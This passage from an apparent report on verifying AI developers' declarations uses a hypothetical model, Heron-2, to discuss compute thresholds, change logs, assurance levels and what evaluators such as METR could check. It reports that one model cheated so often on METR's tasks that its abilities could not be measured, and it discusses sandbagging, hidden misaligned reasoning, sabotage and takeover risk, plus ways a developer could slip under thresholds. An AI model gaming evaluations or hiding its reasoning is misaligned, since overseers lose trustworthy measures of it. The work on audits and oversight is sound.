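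An error in the original developer's declaration also affects companies that modify the model. If Heron-2 really took 1.26 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the limit is 4.2 × 10²⁴ instead of 2.8 × 10²⁴. A company that used 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and trusted the declared figure would take on duties it didn't have. One that used 5 × 10²⁴ would correctly conclude that it was a provider, but it wouldn't know that it had modified a model with systemic risk.

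A modifier that becomes a provider has to document only its own changes, and its copyright policy and training-data summary cover only the data it added. The European Commission expects most fine-tuning to fall below the limit, but according to the law firm Slaughter and May, it also expects the rule to apply to more companies in future as they use more compute for modifications.

The rule seems to leave a gap just below the systemic-risk threshold. If a company trains Heron-2 with another 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the modified model's total is 1.04 × 10²⁵ FLOP. But the added compute is only 24% of the original model's, so the company doesn't meet the criterion for becoming a provider. Heron-2's developer is responsible only for its own version, so possibly nobody would have to notify the Commission. The one-third rule is only indicative, so the Commission could still decide that the change was significant.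 It could also designate the model on other grounds.

The guidelines are also unclear about how to treat a company that makes many small modifications. They refer to the compute used for "the modification" and don't specify whether a modifier has to add up successive rounds of training. For example, 40 weekly rounds that each take 1% of the original compute would together exceed the one-third limit. An auditor should ask for the running total, because a company could otherwise stay below the limit indefinitely by working in small steps.

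Sometimes it is hard to tell who made the modification. A bank might fine-tune Heron-2 through the developer's service, supplying the data but never receiving the weights. The Commission decides such cases individually and considers control over the weights an important factor. If the developer counts as the modifier, the bank's version may be part of Heron-2's lifecycle, and the developer's documentation would have to cover it.

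### Vehicles

Other regulators have long dealt with products whose software changes after approval. The most detailed system for this is UN Regulation 156 (UN, 2021), which covers software updates for cars, lorries, trailers and farm vehicles. It builds on type approval, in which an authority approves a design before the manufacturer sells vehicles of that type.

One of the regulation's two kinds of identifier for approved software is the RX Software Identification Number (RXSWIN), where X stands for the regulation that the software helps the vehicle meet, such as Regulation 79 for steering. The manufacturer also keeps a register that auditors can inspect. It lists every relevant software version behind each number, before and after an update, with data such as hashes for checking the software.

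The RXSWIN changes only if an update leads to a new or extended approval. If a manufacturer corrects a spelling mistake in the steering software's error messages, the file's hash changes and the register gets a new entry, but the RXSWIN stays the same. If the manufacturer changes how strongly the car steers itself and the approval has to be extended, the RXSWIN changes as well. Readers can therefore tell from the RXSWIN which approval the software belongs to without interpreting every small change.

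Before each update, the manufacturer must assess whether the update affects an approved system, or adds or alters functions that were absent or switched off at the time of approval. It must also consider whether entries in the approval file need changing and whether the test results still cover the vehicle. The manufacturer then records the update's purpose, which systems the update may affect, whether approval was sought, and confirmation that the update passed its tests. It notifies the authority of modifications that affect the vehicle type's technical performance or the required documentation. The authority can accept that the vehicle still complies or ask for another test report.

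Inspectors can read the RXSWIN through the vehicle's standard diagnostic port. If the vehicle doesn't store the number, the manufacturer must declare the software versions to the authority and update the declaration with each new version. Authorities can also use the register for recalls and periodic inspections.

No authority could test every update, so much of the system depends on the manufacturer's procedures. The manufacturer needs a certificate for its update management system. The certificate lasts at most three years, and the authority can withdraw it. *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, from the UK's approval authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency, describes the work as auditing, in which the agency assesses the management system and interviews the people involved.

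Vehicle regulators still disagree about which authorities should see manufacturers' records and which should check them. Japan has asked whether authorities other than the one that granted an approval should have access to the manufacturer's register, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Questions concerning RxSWIN procedures*. Germany reported a case in which one authority certified the management system and another approved the vehicle, which made assessment and enforcement harder. Germany wants the same authority to do both, but the UK objected that this would have huge consequences for manufacturers that work with several authorities, according to summaries on GlobalAutoRegs. AI developers regulated by the EU, California and New York will probably raise the same objection.

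### Voting systems, gaming machines and medical devices

In the United States, the federal Election Assistance Commission certifies voting systems, and each state decides whether to require its certificate. An accredited laboratory tests the system and compiles the reviewed source code under controlled conditions to produce a "trusted build." Election officials can hash the software on their own machines, for instance after delivery or before an election, and compare the results with the hashes of the trusted build. A modified system has to go through testing and certification again, unless the laboratory and the commission agree that the change is too minor to matter.

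Casino regulators rely on a similar comparison. The regulator or an approved laboratory examines a slot machine's program and records its "signature", which here usually means a hash, not a digital signature. An inspector can then read the signature from a machine in the casino, often with separate equipment, and compare it with the approved one. The manufacturer generally needs approval for a changed program before a casino can install it. This makes even small corrections slow, but the inspector only has to check whether the two signatures match.

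The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device makers get some changes approved in advance. The maker submits a predetermined change control plan that describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. Congress wrote these plans into law in 2022. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. For example, a company whose software looks for tumours in scans could plan to retrain it on images from new scanners, provided it still finds at least 95% of the tumours in a fixed test set. If the FDA approves the plan, the company can release each retrained version that meets it without submitting another application. A change outside the plan needs a new application if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

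| System | What the regulator has on file | Who checks the product in use | What leads to a new approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | Approved type and software identification number; the manufacturer keeps the register of versions and hashes | Manufacturer, approval authority and vehicle inspectors | A change that affects the approval |
| Voting systems | Certified configuration and hashes of the trusted build | Election officials | Any change that isn't too minor to matter |
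| Gaming machines | Approved program and its signature | Casino inspectors | Generally any change to the approved program |
| Medical devices | Approved device and, where the maker has one, its change plan | Mostly the maker; the FDA can inspect its records | A significant change outside the plan |

### What would work for a model updated weekly

Pairing an approval number with hashes suits language models well. Heron-2's developer could keep one declaration number while the audited findings still apply, and record a new hash for every build. The service could return both with each answer, much as a car's RXSWIN can be read through the diagnostic port. Outsiders would also need a register, which they lacked for the configuration codes that Ristea and Mavroudis collected from OpenAI.

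Language model developers also have to ask, as car manufacturers do before each update, whether the old test results still cover the product. This is harder to answer for a language model because its abilities share the same weights. A car maker can usually separate the steering software from the radio, and so show that a change to the radio does not affect the steering approval. But a week of training on computer code could also change how Heron-2 answers questions about viruses, and the developer can find this out only by testing.

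Requiring approval for every change before release, as with voting systems and gaming machines, doesn't suit a service that changes every week. A laboratory that needed a month to test Heron-2 would always be several versions behind. Checks on machines in use are also hard to apply to hosted models, because they rely on an election official having physical access to the voting machine. A regulator would need server inspections or attested answers instead.

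The FDA's approach is probably the most useful for frequent updates, if the developer and the auditor agree on a plan when they finish the first audit. For Heron-2, the plan might allow edits to the system prompt after the model is tested on 200 standard questions about refusals, and further training of up to 1% of the declared compute after the laboratory's main capability tests are repeated. The developer would have to tell the auditor before adding a tool, weakening a filter or starting a longer training run.

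The plan has to compare each version with the one that the laboratory tested. If it compared each version only with the previous week's and allowed a drop of one percentage point each time, the refusal rate could fall from 98% to 78% in 20 weeks without breaking the rule. The auditor should also account for the number of tests. With a false-alarm rate of 5% per test, a developer that changed nothing important would have a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in 52 weekly tests. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 0.1% per test reduces that chance to about 5%, but each test then needs about two and a half times as many answers to keep 80% power.

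Even a good plan covers only the abilities that somebody thought to test. The tumour software has one main task to measure, but Heron-2's users may discover a use that the plan doesn't test. The developer and auditor should therefore set a date for a full new audit, to be held even if every update has stayed within the plan.

### The change log

The developer can record all of this in a change log, adding an entry for each change before it reaches users. Entries for emergency fixes could follow within a day. The log below continues the record for Heron-2's free accounts, using shortened, invented hashes. Each entry gives one hash for the weights and one for the whole configuration.

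| Date | Change | Old and new hash | Tests rerun | Declarations affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 April | System prompt changed from version 7 to version 8 | Weights a41f, unchanged; configuration 09c2 to 5be7 | 200 questions on refusals | Identity record |
| 6 May | Biology filter made less sensitive | Weights a41f, unchanged; configuration 5be7 to e21c | Biology misuse tests with the filter on | Identity record; model card's description of the filters |
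| 2 June | Further training on computer code, 3 × 10²³ FLOP | Weights a41f to d803; configuration e21c to 77aa | All of the laboratory's tests | Identity record; model card; technical documentation, with compute now 8.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 9 June | Return to the May version after complaints | Weights d803 to a41f; configuration 77aa to e21c | None, because both hashes match the entry of 6 May | Identity record; documentation marks the June version as withdrawn |

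The filter change of 6 May doesn't affect the laboratory's finding on dangerous capabilities, because the laboratory tested Heron-2 with its filters off. The change could still matter a great deal to users, so it needs its own entry and tests. The training of 2 June took 3.6% of the declared compute, above the plan's 1% threshold, so the developer had to tell the auditor and repeat every test.

The person who approves each entry should sign it, and the developer should send the auditor a hash of the whole log every week so that the auditor can detect any later rewriting. If a user complains about an answer from 4 June, the auditor can look up the configuration for that day and see that the answer came from weights d803, which the service ran for only one week. The developer should also keep those weights, even though it has withdrawn them.

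## Deciding how much an audit can rely on a declaration

Heron-2's auditor now has several kinds of evidence. A lodged hash fixes which files the developer means, a cloud company's invoices limit the compute figure, and some important facts still come only from the developer. If the audit report presents all of this evidence the same way, a regulator can't tell which parts the auditor checked.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

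In other industries, auditors tell readers whether they offer "limited" or "reasonable" assurance. Brundage and colleagues adapt this idea to AI companies with four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4. At each higher level, the auditor checks more of what the company says instead of accepting it on trust.

| Level | Time and access | Main methods | Still taken on trust | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
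| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; requests to several versions of a model, with filters on or off; a few internal documents | The auditor's own tests for dangerous capabilities; interviews with key staff | Most of the company's statements | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months; some access to the model's internals; samples of training and test logs; records of how the company divides its compute | Repeating some of the company's tests; comparing the audited and deployed models; interviews across departments | That the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more |
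| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models, training data and detailed compute records | Continuous monitoring of models, deployments and compute | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams; inspections at short notice | Hardware attestation, tamper-evident logs, taking sample chips apart, rewards for whistleblowers | That nobody has a completely new way to evade the checks | Several million dollars a year |

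AAL-2 is the first level that requires auditors to compare the audited model with the deployed one. At this level, auditors are supposed to draw conclusions mainly from direct evidence. Suppose an auditor spends four months testing Heron-2 and reading its logs but never checks which model the service runs. The auditor would then still be relying on the developer's word for the claim that matters most to the public, that users get a model with the tested properties.

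Brundage and colleagues suggest that AAL-2 auditors develop statistical signatures of models for this comparison. Like other external tests, these signatures can rule out some kinds of substitution but not all.

Audits provide less support for declared compute figures. Brundage and colleagues expect that auditors at the lower levels will probably have to take claims about compute on trust, because compute accounting is technically hard. AAL-3 is the first level at which they imagine an auditor concluding that a company has no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size. A regulator therefore shouldn't treat an AAL-1 audit of Heron-2 as support for the model's declared training compute of 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

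In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable and said early pilots had already taken place. They expected AAL-2 to be feasible by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in standard methods and in protecting intellectual property. They were much less certain of their dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4, possibly early and late 2027. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

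### What outside evaluators received and relied on

METR, a research organisation that tests leading AI models, has been unusually open about what it takes from companies. In November 2025, METR reported on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It estimated that the model would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a person about 2 hours 40 minutes. It also concluded that OpenAI's models were very unlikely to cause an AI takeover within six months if current trends held. That conclusion relied partly on a list of assurances from OpenAI, including these:

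- OpenAI had not artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities.
- It had not directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning.
- It had shared any techniques or tools known to improve the model's performance drastically.
- It knew of no evidence that directly contradicted METR's main results.
- The measured capabilities fitted the trend expected from the growth in effective training compute.

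"We have not independently verified these statements," METR wrote, adding that it assumed they were true. The assurance about compute mattered because METR's forecast could fail if OpenAI increased its compute unusually fast. The list doesn't include an assurance that METR tested the same weights OpenAI released, and an auditor following METR's example would do well to add one.

For its June review of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) had access to the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version (presumably one without the usual safeguards), the model's raw reasoning, and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire. METR used both versions through OpenAI's API, so it had no files to hash and relied on OpenAI to tell it which checkpoint it was testing.

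The model cheated so often that METR could not measure its abilities reliably. It could handle tasks of about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, and of more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR judged that the model was not far beyond the state of the art, but because its own test was unreliable, it based this judgment on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared.

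OpenAI's communications and legal team also had to approve the text. METR says it didn't change any conclusions as a result, but that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warns that its evaluation "shouldn't be interpreted as robust formal oversight or accountability".

METR has reviewed Anthropic's written arguments about risk. For one review (METR, 2026), it received an unredacted copy of the company's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. For a later review, of a section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report, it received a draft internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tries to mark each conclusion that relies on non-public evidence, so readers know which ones they can't check. A review like this is better at finding gaps in an argument than at finding false records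 behind it.

In November 2026, OpenAI arranged for evaluators to work inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of access to a handful of models, selected internal tests, transcripts from earlier training and test runs, and safety documents. Transluce can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to provide it.

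OpenAI may also request redactions, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce takes no payment and will report which requests OpenAI refused. The documents and transcripts go beyond what an AAL-1 auditor usually sees. But six weeks is much shorter than an AAL-2 audit, and the published terms don't include a comparison with the deployed models.

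NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee level" access. Transluce says its access isn't comparable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan to have six people at OpenAI for four months. By 4 December, Apollo was complaining that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, as saying that OpenAI had limited the assessment to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI calls this a mischaracterisation. Apollo's agreement lets it explain the limits of its work publicly, so readers should at least learn what it could not examine.

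In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that OpenAI presents the pilots as meeting its commitments under the White House accord, and finds this plausible. As of 6 December 2026, none of the accord's signatories appears to have published a completed audit under it. They still had more than three weeks to hire their auditors.

### Objections to demanding stronger evidence

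Disagreements about audits are mostly over how much an auditor may see, publish and delay. Developers don't necessarily object to audits themselves. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI endorsed a US proposal to require them.

The cost of an audit is a serious objection for smaller developers. Heron-2's 5.9 million chip-hours would cost about $12 million at $2 an hour. An AAL-1 audit would add 2.5% to 5% to that, and an AAL-2 audit at least 8%. Brundage and colleagues, some of whom work for organisations that evaluate AI companies, call their price estimates very uncertain. They answer the objection by reserving the higher levels for cases where a mistake would be especially harmful or the company has a strong incentive to cut corners. A developer just below a compute threshold arguably has such an incentive.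 Cost is also a poor reason to refuse the simplest checks, since comparing two hashes takes minutes and many outside tests cost only a few dollars.

Companies also want to protect trade secrets. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) summarises a Reuters report that both companies had tried to control what independent evaluators publish. OpenAI defended cuts as a way to protect confidential information. METR thinks it reasonable for a developer to check a report for accidental disclosures, but this becomes a problem if the same contract lets the developer block an unfavourable conclusion. An auditor can avoid this by agreeing with the company that it may remove a confidential number but not the sentence stating whether the auditor could verify it.

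Auditors can also limit leaks themselves. METR (2026) sorts information into six confidentiality levels and restricts details of unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who use codenames. Brundage and colleagues note that companies already share secrets during mergers, using isolated "clean rooms" and staff who take no part in related business decisions.

The security of the weights is a stronger reason for caution, because a thief who copied them could run the model without its filters. Brundage and colleagues report that at least two leading AI companies have had research-related intellectual property stolen. Auditors can reduce the risk of theft by working on the developer's premises or running their tests on secure hardware. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried using secure hardware, but only on small systems outside production. An identity check doesn't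 require the weights to leave the company, because the auditor can watch staff hash them.

Developers could also give the most sensitive work to internal auditors who report to the board. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, find that this exposes less information but raises more doubts about independence. They suggest combining internal staff with outside specialists. Brundage and colleagues don't think internal audit is independent enough to provide credible assurance by itself. For Heron-2, an internal auditor could hash every server, and the outside auditor could repeat the check on a random sample.

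Speed is the hardest objection to answer. Krywko points out in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Gomez and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so a four-month AAL-2 audit could finish after the next model's release. Apollo Research says that, until recently, outsiders often tested the final checkpoint shortly before release. Testing this late makes it easier to match the tested model with the released one, but leaves little time to act on the results. It also misses risks from models the company already uses internally, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026).

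Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine different parts of a company at different intervals. Auditors could review its decision-making once or twice a year, examine major releases as they happen, and monitor the live service automatically. They then wouldn't have to repeat the whole audit for every release, but a model with new abilities would still cause a delay because someone has to test those abilities.

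### Conditions and expiry dates

An audit finding should state the conditions under which it holds. Brundage and colleagues list the model version, the safety configuration and the way users reach the model, along with criteria for which changes require another review. If a finding omits these, a hospital might read that "Heron-2" refuses dangerous requests and then connect to it through a service that lacks the filters the auditor tested.

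METR (2026) does something similar with documents. It expected Anthropic to revise the public version of its February risk report and promised to review the report again if the changes materially affected METR's opinions. Readers can therefore tell which text METR assessed.

Conditions cover changes that somebody notices. A finding also needs an expiry date, because the developer may fail to report a change and because a result can become outdated while the model stays the same. Gomez and colleagues explain that assurance about a model's behaviour weakens quickly as people discover new ways around its safeguards. If someone publishes such a method in August, Heron-2's June refusal test may no longer be a good guide, even though both its hashes still match.

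How long a statement stays valid depends on what it describes. "The developer lodged this hash on 2 April" stays true indefinitely, as does a correct compute figure for a finished run. A statement about the live service goes out of date soonest, so the auditor might include an expiry date: "On 30 June, the 59 servers we chose at random ran weights a41f with configuration e21c. This finding lapses on 30 September, or earlier if either hash changes outside the agreed plan."

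No agreed standard defines which changes are large enough to end a finding early, so the plan for updates has to define them, preferably before the auditor or the developer knows the result.

### Grading the Heron-2 filing

Suppose Heron-2's filing contains only the five lines in the table. The auditor can grade each line as "stated" if only the developer's word supports it, "fixed" if someone outside the company holds a dated copy, and "checked" if the auditor has compared it with independent evidence.

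| Line in the filing | Grade and evidence in hand | What the evidence supports | Cheapest next check | Wording the auditor could sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model is called Heron-2 | Stated: the name alone | Which product the filing concerns | Ask for an identity record for each configuration | "The developer calls the model Heron-2. We did not use this name to identify the weights." |
| The version of 24 March has the hash a41f | Fixed: the regulator has held the hash since 2 April | Which files the developer declared | Watch the developer hash the files on a server | "The developer declared weights a41f on 2 April. We have not checked which weights the service runs." |
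| The attached model card describes Heron-2 | Fixed: a saved, dated copy | What the developer had told the public by then | Ask the laboratory for its own report | "In its model card, the developer reports that a laboratory found no dangerous capabilities. We have not confirmed this." |
| Training took 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Stated: a number without a method | What the developer claims about its position below the EU threshold | Ask for the calculation | "The developer reports 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. We have not verified this figure." |
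| The tested and served models are identical | Stated: the developer's word | Only that the developer made the claim | Compare the hash in the laboratory's report with a41f | "The developer states that the models are identical. We have no independent evidence of this." |

None of the five lines is "checked" yet, although the filing looks fairly complete. The auditor can improve on that within a few days.

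The developer might reply that it calculated the compute figure by multiplying six by 70 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens. The auditor could then sign a statement that reads, "The figure follows from the developer's parameter and token counts. We have not verified the token count." The line would still be marked "stated", because both inputs came from the developer.

Invoices sent directly by the cloud company would be independent evidence. If they show 5.9 million chip-hours, the chips could have performed 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP at peak speed, so the run stayed below 10²⁵ only if utilisation was under about 48%. The auditor could then sign: "The invoiced chip-hours put this run below 10²⁵ FLOP if utilisation was under 48%. The developer reports 40%, which we have not measured." The auditor has now "checked" the chip-hours but not the total FLOP. A regulator who reads this statement knows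 to ask about utilisation and about any compute outside the run that also counts.

The last line fails its first check because the laboratory's report gives a different hash. The identity records confirm that the laboratory tested the earlier checkpoint with the filters off.

The developer may have meant only that both versions belong to the same model family, so the auditor should ask before suggesting deceit. The developer still has to change the sentence in the filing. The auditor could sign this statement: "The laboratory tested the checkpoint of 3 March. The developer declared the checkpoint of 24 March. We will not apply the laboratory's finding to the declared model until the laboratory has repeated its main tests on that model."
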